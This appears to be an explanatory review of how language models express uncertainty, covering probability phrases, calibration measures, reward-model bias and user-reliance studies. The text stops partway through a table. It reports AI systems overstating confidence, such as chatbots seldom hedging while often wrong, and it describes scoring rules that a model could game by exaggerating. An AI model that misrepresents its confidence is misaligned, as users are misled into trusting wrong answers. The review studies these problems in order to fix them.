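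Finally, interpretations of probability phrases vary with language and culture. In two studies of the climate panel's phrases, British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the official meanings, while Chinese readers' differed much more and varied more from person to person. Ho and colleagues note that even organisations that share a language define phrases differently, with "unlikely" meaning 20–45% on the US intelligence scale and 15–20% on the British one. In the 17-language survey, interpretations were more alike across languages when the range was printed beside the phrase, which suggests that including numbers is especially useful in multilingual assistants.

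### Who prefers words and who prefers numbers

People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them as numbers, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people express uncertainty and how language models imitate them. This is understandable, since a speaker rarely has an exact probability in mind and a vague phrase is harder to prove wrong, while a listener who has to make a decision wants to know how big the risk is.

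The tendency depends on the setting. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which speakers in medicine and intelligence work preferred numbers, especially when the consequences were serious. But in a survey that Andreadis and colleagues cite, only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests.

Most people in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed wanted numbers, either alone or with words. People in six of the samples could choose a combination, and at least half wanted numbers alone in only one of those six. Among 210 cancer patients, 38% wanted both, 28% wanted only words, 16% wanted only numbers and the rest had no preference. Other research has found that people who are more comfortable with numbers like receiving them more.

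These preferences can change with experience. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that, over eight years, added numbers to its probability phrases, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first because they feared the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them.

### How numbers mislead

A percentage alone doesn't specify its reference class, the set of cases it describes. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Forecasters mean that it rains on about three in ten of the days for which they make this forecast. Many people thought it would rain for 30% of the day, or over 30% of the region. New York was the only city where a majority chose the forecasters' meaning. "70% sure" also leaves out the reference class, and somebody teaching a robot might well take it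 to mean that the robot has learned 70% of the task.

Percentages are particularly hard to combine. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people has a disease, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? Casscells and others gave doctors and medical students a problem of this kind in 1978, and only 18% answered correctly. Such problems are easier with natural frequencies, which are counts from one imagined group. Of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive. The chance is therefore about 1 in 51, or 2%.

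Researchers disagree about why this works. Some argue that human minds evolved to handle counts rather than chances of a single event. Others think counts help because they make it obvious that the sick people are a small part of everyone who tested positive. An experiment by Evans and others supports the second view. When they wrote the error rate as 1 in 20 instead of 50 in 1,000, fewer people solved the problem, although both versions were frequencies. If that explanation is right, changing "70%" to "7 out of 10" should help much less when the user has no other number to combine it with.

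Context can affect how likely a numerical probability makes an event seem, just as it affects the meaning of a phrase. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to say, without using numbers, how certain the events seemed. The answers changed with the context. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes an experiment in which people later recalled the chance of catching malaria on a trip. Those who thought the trip was to Calcutta remembered a higher number than those who thought it was to Honolulu.

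A number can also suggest more precision than the speaker has. Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners usually treat round numbers as approximate, so "70%" conveys more uncertainty than "72%". A program that prints "71.8%" doesn't give readers this cue, even if its estimate is no better than a person's guess.

In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people with higher numeracy, or skill with numbers, gave ranges that matched the official ones better, with a correlation of 0.25. This relationship is moderate, so designers can't safely assume that numerate users will understand a system or that other users won't.

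### A 70% chance in four forms

Suppose that the chair-building arm is 70% sure that it has found the right hole for the next leg. The user can let it continue or spend two minutes checking, and a misplaced leg costs ten minutes. Not checking costs an average of 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 minutes, so the user should check. They should skip the check only if the chance of success is above 80%. (These figures are invented, apart from the readings of "likely" in the first row, which are the study averages from the health review.)

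| Message | What a reader might take it to mean | Average cost of not checking |
|---|---|---|
| "This is likely the right hole" | 66% to 94% | 3.4 to 0.6 minutes |
| "I'm 70% sure this is the right hole" | 70% | 3 minutes |
| "This is likely (66–100%) the right hole" | 83%, the middle of the range | 1.7 minutes |
| "I'm right in about 7 out of 10 cases like this" | 70% | 3 minutes |

"Likely" is the correct word for 70% on the climate, US, British and NATO scales. But a reader who takes it to mean 72% will check the hole, while one who takes it to mean 90% will not. The reader's opinion of robots may also change the probability they take the word to mean, as a base rate does.

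When a robot arm assembling a chair reports that it is "70% sure", the user sees the number but not its reference class (what the 70% is a percentage of). The user may think that the leg is 70% of the way in, or that the arm has mastered 70% of chair assembly. Even a user who understands the message perfectly may feel that 70% is high without working out the consequences of a mistake.

Printing a range beside the word could help or make matters worse here, depending on the range. The climate panel's range contains 70%, but it also contains 99%, and a reader who assumes the middle will skip the check. The US intelligence range for "likely" is 55–80%, and its middle, 67.5%, would lead to the right decision.

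"7 out of 10 cases like this" comes closest to stating a reference class, and it makes the three failures easier to picture. But the user still has to guess whether "like this" means legs of this chair, every chair the arm has built, or every time it was 70% sure. The phrase may not match any set of cases the arm has recorded. If the arm practiced only with the seat in one place and somebody has just moved the seat, it has no record of cases like this one, and the phrase implies experience the arm doesn't have. A frequency is a good choice only when the system can identify the cases it counted.

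### The case for words, numbers and both

Wallsten and Budescu reject the traditional advice that numbers are always better. They point out that phrases can convey how vague the speaker's knowledge is as well as a probability. A learner whose estimate would move from 50% to 90% after one more demonstration has little reason to announce "70%". But Wallsten and Budescu also note that a numerical range can express imprecision while showing more clearly than words where the estimate lies. The remaining advantage of words alone is that people find them natural. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* finds that the research unanimously criticises using words without numbers.

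Using numbers alone avoids most of the disagreement between readers and lets anyone who keeps a record check whether the speaker is calibrated. A speaker who says "likely" and turns out to be wrong can always claim to have meant 55%. The best argument against using numbers alone is that some users want a word to help them judge whether a figure is high or low.

The evidence favours giving a probability word with the number next to it. In the climate and intelligence experiments, this brought readers closer to the intended meaning than a word alone or a word with a separate table. However, neither experiment included a group that saw only the number, so they cannot show whether the word helped.

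The word can also do harm if its official meaning differs greatly from ordinary usage. European drug labels use "common" for side effects that affect 1–10% of patients, but lay readers take it to mean about 59% on average. Knapp and others found in a randomised trial that combining the recommended words with numbers increased the perceived risk of side effects. A patient who reads "common (up to 10%)" gets two conflicting messages and may believe the more frightening one.

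Budescu recommends using probability phrases that match ordinary usage and don't overlap, and giving a numerical range every time a phrase appears. Authors could narrow the range whenever their evidence allowed it. One of his examples is "likely (65%–75%)", which would suit the chair arm if it had enough evidence for a range that narrow.

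## Matching a model's words to its confidence

A message such as "likely (65%–75%)" helps the owner of the chair arm only if the arm is right about 70% of the time when it shows that message. So a system first needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right, and then words that match that estimate. Language models often get one of these steps wrong.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

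A language model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The easiest confidence figure to compute is the average probability of the tokens in the answer, but this reflects wording as well as content. If a model gives 45% to "New York City" and 45% to "NYC", it looks undecided between two answers that mean the same thing. Many companies also hide these probabilities from outside developers. In models that reason at length before answering, the figure tends to be too high. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer are nearly certain.

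A system can also estimate its confidence from how much several models disagree. The robot Simon did this using the votes of its hypotheses. A developer can ask several language models the same question and count how many give the same answer, though this takes several times as much computation.

A developer can also collect votes from a single model by asking it the same question repeatedly. If seven of ten replies name the same year, the confidence figure is 70%. A refinement called semantic uncertainty first groups the replies by meaning, so that "NYC" and "New York City" count as one answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) found that it did best on average among the established methods compared. But agreement only shows that a model is consistent, and a model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it in all ten replies.

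Finally, the developer can ask the model how sure it is. This works with any chat model and takes only a few extra words. But the reply is also generated text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the agreement among repeated answers. Earlier studies cited in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually rate their confidence between 80% and 100%.

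### Expected calibration error

To check any of these figures, researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented model that has answered 100 questions.

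| Answers in group | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 20 | 40% | 10 | 50% | 10 points | 2.0 |

The ECE is 12.5 points, or 0.125. The model is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the last, but ECE treats both kinds of error alike.

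This model got 68 answers right. A model that gave the same answers but labelled each one "68% sure" would have an ECE of zero, so researchers also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.65, while the one that always gives 68% has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Most users would be better off with the first model, despite its worse calibration.

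Xu and colleagues asked three models to estimate how many of ten questions they could answer, and collected the answers separately. They compared this with asking for an answer and a confidence figure together. Averaged over nine science subjects, the method cut GPT-4o's expected calibration error, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 23.2 to 13.2 points, and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 33.2 to 13.8. The paper's column of averages swaps these two models, so the 58% improvement it reports for GPT-4o is actually Claude's. The method could overcorrect on easy subjects, and Claude's error on college biology rose from 4.2 to 17.1 points. More importantly for a user, an estimate of six out of ten doesn't identify which four answers to check.

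### From a figure to a phrase

Suppose an assistant is right about half the time on questions about old local elections, and it tells a user that a certain candidate "almost certainly" won. The user sees the same sentence whatever caused the error, but the developer's fix depends on the cause. If nine of the assistant's ten drafts named that candidate, the phrase matches the model's confidence, but that confidence is too high and needs correcting. If the drafts were split five to five, the confidence is right and the developer needs to correct the wording.

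A program that looks up its phrase in a table like Kent's can't make the second mistake, but chat assistants seldom work this way. The model usually writes the hedge along with the answer, without calculating a separate confidence figure, and often it doesn't hedge at all. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

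### Turning hedges into scores

To measure the calibration of phrases, researchers have to convert them into numbers. Earlier studies relied on a list of 18 phrases, which leaves out most of what a chatbot might write. To build a larger collection, Tao and colleagues had four language models answer 200 questions in sentences that ranged from full confidence to refusal, and sampled 10,000 of these sentences. Five online workers rated the confidence of each one from 0 to 100.

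The researchers then discarded about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings, keeping those within one standard deviation of the average that careful workers gave for that level of confidence. They kept only sentences with at least three remaining ratings, which left 1,622. This filtering removed careless ratings, such as a score of 100 for a refusal, but also honest ratings from readers who interpret a phrase in an unusual way. Tao and colleagues admit that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable scores for "I believe the answer is apple". Their scores therefore describe a typical reader and hide the disagreement that earlier research on verbal probabilities found.

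They used some of the leftover ratings to train a mapper, a small model that reads a sentence and predicts its score. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 13.5 for GPT-5 on the same task. The comparison favours the mapper somewhat because it learned from ratings that had passed the same filter. But the mapper processed a whole benchmark in about a second, while GPT-5 took 11 minutes.

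They used the mapper to score the hedges that models write when they answer factual questions. The table below gives some of the results on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult questions. Each cell gives ECE (lower is better), then AUROC (higher is better).

| Model | Hedges by default | Hedges when told to hedge if unsure | Confidence stated as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.72 |
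| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.49 |

GPT-5's default hedges separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Telling it to hedge when unsure barely changed this, although its numerical confidence estimates were fairly informative. The same instruction made Claude Sonnet 4's hedges the best in the table, but its numerical estimates were useless. Developers evidently have to test each model to know whether it should express confidence in words or numbers.

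The AUROC figures count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, while the ECE figures leave refusals out. A model that declines the questions it would have got wrong can therefore get a high AUROC even if it hedges poorly when it does answer.

Users shouldn't have to ask a model to hedge, so Tao and colleagues also tried training one to do it by default. They sampled ten answers to each question from a small model, Qwen3-8B, converted the agreement among them into one of five confidence levels, and trained the model on sentences that expressed that level. On ordinary search questions, its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, its ECE fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. One likely reason is that the agreement among Qwen's answers was poorly calibrated there, with an ECE of 0.49, and the training can only fix a mismatch between the model's words and that agreement.

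### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

People often learn that a particular friend's "maybe" means yes. Users could likewise learn how confident a model is when it uses a particular phrase, as long as it used each phrase for about the same level of confidence every time. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

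For each sentence a model wrote, researchers sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict it. They treated this share as the model's internal confidence and averaged it over sentences that contained the same phrase. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the phrase's average would be 0.7.

| Model | Error on new questions from the same set | Error on a different set | Spread between phrases |
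|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The errors measure the gap between a phrase's value and the model's internal confidence when it used the phrase again. For GPT-5, a user who had learned what "probably" meant in one subject could expect to be off by about 26 points in another. This is partly because a phrase's value varied with the difficulty of the questions. In many of the models, the same phrase went with higher internal confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate.

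Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much steadier, but this may be because its phrases differ so little in value. The standard deviation of those values, shown in the last column, was only 8% of their average. If every phrase goes with nearly the same internal confidence, its value is easy to predict but gives the user very little information, as with the model that always gives 68%.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set to another, but this consistency came largely from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. With models like these, a user can reasonably take any hedge as a sign of doubt, but shouldn't infer much from whether the model wrote "probably" or "I think".

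These 2026 results compare a model's words with its consistency, not with the truth, so a model could score well and still be wrong most of the time when it writes "probably". Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

### Why models sound too sure

Companies train chat assistants partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the company trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers that express doubt, the assistant will learn not to express it.

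In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached high and low confidence scores to copies of the same answer. Reward models consistently rated the copy with the high confidence score higher, even when people had rejected the answer. After preference training, models also rated their own confidence mostly near the top of a ten-point scale, while earlier versions of the same models used more of the scale.

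The bias seems to be mainly against expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with phrases like "I'm certain" 0.82, and statements with hedges −1.86. The people whose choices made up the training data also tended to reject hedged statements, but they didn't favor expressions of certainty. Training with such a reward model would teach an assistant to state things flatly, as ChatGPT did with the news articles.

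Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model on a public ranking. All of them scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this preface to the right answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

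Some evidence points the other way. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and others in which preference training made models' token probabilities less calibrated but their stated percentages better calibrated. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined preferences between answers to questions about images, with GPT-4V as the judge instead of a person. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Some of these hedges, such as "appears to be", may be good ways to describe a photograph. But the paper also found that model judges can favour hedged answers even when the content is the same, so replacing human judges with models may only replace one style bias with a different one.

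A model may also pick up the habit of expressing absolute certainty from the text it learns from, before preference training begins. Ulmer and colleagues found that 100 appears exceptionally often among the percentages in newspaper articles, frequently in quotes from people expressing absolute certainty.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of inflated confidence inside two small models with about 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers swapped in the correct one and had the model rate that instead. They concentrated on cases where the model rated its wrong answer much higher than the correct one, and traced which internal components caused the difference.

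A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, produced most of the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. When the researchers cut 3,000 of the model's more than 500,000 internal connections, that preference shrank by 74–79%. Largely the same components produced it on different sets of questions, which suggests a general tendency.

Adjusting these components while the model was rating its confidence cut Qwen's ECE on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11. In Llama, the adjustment with the lowest ECE, 0.018, did not give the most accurate confidence ratings overall. A strong adjustment may push every rating towards the same low figure, which improves calibration but loses information about which answers are better. The study covers only numerical ratings, so it doesn't show whether the same components make a model say "definitely" without justification.

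### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can avoid relying on raters' tastes by rewarding confidence directly, for questions with known answers. The reward has to make honesty the best policy. A scoring rule that does this is called proper, and the most common one is the Brier score:

Penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

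| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

If the penalty is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if its answer is right, 0 if wrong), the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the model could lower it by exaggerating. With a true chance of 60%, for example, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%.

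The average Brier score over many answers also reflects how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. The two invented models from earlier tie at 0.218 because the one with worse calibration is better at this separation.

A penalty on confidence alone would have a loophole, since a model could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. Damani and colleagues close it by adding a point for being right:

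Reward = 1 if right, 0 if wrong, minus the Brier penalty

An honest model with a 60% chance of being right now scores an average of 0.36, which is 0.60 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.24, while the absurd answer scores 0. The best strategy is provably to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, wouldn't work here. Its average penalty at 60% is about 0.67, more than the 0.60 for correctness, so the absurd answer would score higher.

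They used this reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining several passages, and they removed some of those passages. For comparison, they trained the same model with the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
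| Reward with Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the usual reward was right 63% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. The Brier penalty almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. The average calibration error was still 21 percentage points on other kinds of questions, which users will often ask.

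*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward another way, by averaging over users with every level of risk tolerance. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score to the probabilities a model gives to each confidence figure it might write. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

For the many requests to an assistant that have no known answer to check against, developers can try to correct the reward model. Leng and colleagues retrained theirs to score high stated confidence above low on answers people had chosen, and low above high on answers they had rejected. With one model, this reduced ECE on school mathematics problems by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates hedged answers from direct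 ones, and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct wording higher on questions where they could pick out the right answer, and hedged wording higher where they couldn't.

Most of these rewards apply to numbers. To train an assistant's hedges the same way, a developer could use a mapper to convert each hedge into a score and then apply the Brier penalty. The assistant would then learn to use hedges as the typical rater reads them. Tao and colleagues suggest that their mapper is fast enough to use during training.

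### Whether models should hedge like people

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate some of the ways people express doubt, which they call "anthropomimetic uncertainty". They reason that people will treat a chatbot as a conversation partner whatever its designers intend. In human conversation, listeners judge whether a speaker is reliable, and confident speakers lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. These safeguards work poorly with a fluent model whose reasoning the user can't inspect. The researchers therefore recommend that a model use the same expressions for similar probabilities, adapt them to the user, and explain why it is unsure. Of the 53 papers on stated uncertainty that they reviewed, only 19% tried to work the doubt naturally into the answer.

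One objection is that people also hedge for reasons unrelated to doubt, such as politeness to a boss or fear of blame, and a model that imitates people may copy this. Ulmer and colleagues saw this in their own experiment, in which six commercial models answered the same 250 trivia questions while playing different roles. The models almost always expressed uncertainty when playing a citizen addressing a monarch. Their calibration also varied widely between roles.

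Ulmer and colleagues consider this a bias to remove, so they want models to imitate people selectively. But the most useful convention on their list is consistency, and a fixed table of phrases would provide that without imitation. The table could include numbers too, although "likely (65%–75%)" sounds less natural than "I'd imagine so". Imitation is easier to justify for explaining doubt. A user who reads "I'm not sure, because the two sources give different dates" knows what to check, which a percentage alone wouldn't show.

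### Developers' rules on stating uncertainty

OpenAI's first Model Spec listed "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The October 2026 version makes honesty and transparency one of its five basic values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. The update also removed much of the Spec's detailed guidance on style.

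Honesty applies to phrasing as well as to facts. If an assistant drafts ten answers about an election, and five say a candidate won and five say the candidate lost, it is dishonest for the assistant to write that the candidate "almost certainly" won, even if the candidate did win.

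## What users do when a system states its confidence

Accurate confidence wording is useful only if people treat "probably" differently from "almost certainly". Experiments test this by measuring trust (what people say about a system) and acceptance (whether they go along with its answers). Researchers need separate acceptance figures for right and wrong answers to detect overreliance and underreliance.

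Experiments also differ in where the warning came from. In some, researchers scripted the hedges and attached them to both right and wrong answers, so the results show how people react to the words. In others, the warning was based on the model's own confidence, so the results also depend on how accurate that confidence was.

### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes/no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies. Half of these answers were wrong. In two of these three groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge,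 so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right. Everyone could search the web.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Final answer was right | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (out of 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (out of 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

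First-person hedges significantly lowered users' agreement with the system and raised their accuracy, compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges changed both in the same direction, but not significantly. People without AI were the most accurate, which is less surprising given that the system was wrong half the time.

Kim and colleagues then separated right answers from wrong ones in an analysis they had not planned. They reported the accuracy of people's final answers, which the table below converts into acceptance.

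| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same answer reached unaided) | 78% | 35% |
| AI, no hedges | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 52% |

Both kinds of hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. The hedges were random, so they couldn't show anyone which answers were wrong. They probably prompted people to check, which usually confirms a right answer but sometimes exposes a wrong one. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

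The first-person group was also warier of answers without a hedge, accepting 56% of the wrong ones, compared with 67% in the other two AI groups. This may be because more of them attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations. About 21% did so, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Doubt about the system, unlike doubt about one question, carries over to its next answer. General wariness was sensible with this system, but it would not be with one that is usually right.

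On measures of trust, the three AI groups rated the system's competence and honesty about equally, but the first-person group was the least willing to use it. People's reports of their own checking were unreliable. They said they had used the linked sources for 64–72% of answers but clicked a link for only 31–35%, though some may have read only the titles of the links.

### Medium uncertainty in a word game

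A milder expression of doubt than "I'm not sure" may affect users differently. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, regardless of how accurate the model was.

Taken at face value, this means a developer could improve all three by adding "it could be" to every suggestion, right or wrong. But then the phrase wouldn't help the user judge which suggestions were right. It would be a polite formula and perhaps prompt the user to think again, as the random hedges in the medical experiment seem to have done.

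The result may not carry over to factual questions. A Codenames player knows what the words mean and can judge a suggestion without looking anything up, so a slightly tentative partner leaves room for the player's own ideas. Someone asking about a drug dose usually has no ideas of their own. Xu, Song and Lee recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty, but they put accuracy first, especially for hard tasks and weak models. In their interviews, players noticed differences that did not show up in the ratings.

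### The same person in two languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether people react to a hedge the same way in different languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages. For each question, participants saw only the start of the model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

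The researchers combined these choices with a separate test of how often models are wrong when they sound certain.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used confident wording | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Both (the first row times the second) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the last row runs from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese.

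GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more often than in English. The extra hedging does not necessarily protect Japanese speakers from overreliance, because they relied on hedged answers more when reading in Japanese than in English. Hedging is so common in ordinary Japanese that it is weaker evidence of doubt. A company that tunes its hedges on English speakers and then translates them would therefore overestimate how much they reduce reliance in Japanese.

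The figures in the last row are rough because they multiply people's choices about geography by the model's errors on exam questions, and because the researchers had prompted the model to express certainty or doubt in every answer. They also leave out hedged wrong answers, which matter most in Japanese. Earlier work by the same group found that people rely on plain answers even more than on ones that express certainty. When an assistant says nothing about its confidence, most readers thus assume it is confident.

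### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in those answers, whereas the hedges discussed so far did not reflect how sure a model was about the answer shown. The researchers showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. They calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw. In the paper's illustration, the model's confidence in a wrong answer is 46%, but a person who reads the explanation puts the probability that the answer is right at 95%.

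Two gaps describe how people's estimates of a model's accuracy are less accurate than the model's own confidence. The calibration gap is how much further people's estimates are from the model's actual accuracy, measured by expected calibration error. The discrimination gap is how much worse people are at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

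| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

The models had useful information about which answers to doubt, but almost none of it reached readers. With the default explanations, readers also consistently overestimated the models' accuracy.

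Some of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the full range of model confidence, which left the models right only 50–63% of the time. Anyone used to a better success rate would guess too high. But this can't explain the discrimination gap, because AUROC depends only on how people rank the answers. Someone who adds 20 points to every estimate still ranks the answers in the same order.

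In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The explanations came in three lengths, from a single sentence to a median of about 100 words for two of the models. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence). *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but the explanation that followed increased their confidence without improving their accuracy.

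The researchers then used the existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the estimates people had made when the two matched, such as when the explanation said "not sure" and the model's confidence was low, or "sure" and it was high. In this subset both gaps narrowed for all three models, though people's calibration generally remained worse than the models'.

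This is a simulation, and it could overstate or understate the effect. The researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to suit the data, which makes the result look slightly better, although they report that other cut-offs gave similar results. But participants saw wording that matched the model's confidence only about a third of the time, so they had little reason to take it seriously. People might learn to rely on the wording more if they used a system for a few weeks and it consistently matched the system's confidence.

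Better judgement of the answers did not lead to better decisions. For the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own final answers, and matched wording didn't make these more accurate. They went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of them. The wording could warn participants that an answer was doubtful, but they had little specialist knowledge to help them find a better one. In the medical experiment, where people could search the web, their answers did improve.

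### Uncertainty for a whole answer or its parts

A chatbot's answer may contain several claims, some much less reliable than others, so a single confidence percentage can hide which one needs checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed displays with 192 people, who could search the web, on eight medical questions. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, half of which were wrong, and estimated its own uncertainty.

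One group saw a single percentage for the whole answer, which the model had stated when asked. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with a percentage. A third saw the text with words shaded red according to their token probabilities. The fourth saw no information about uncertainty.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers right |
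|---|---|---|---|
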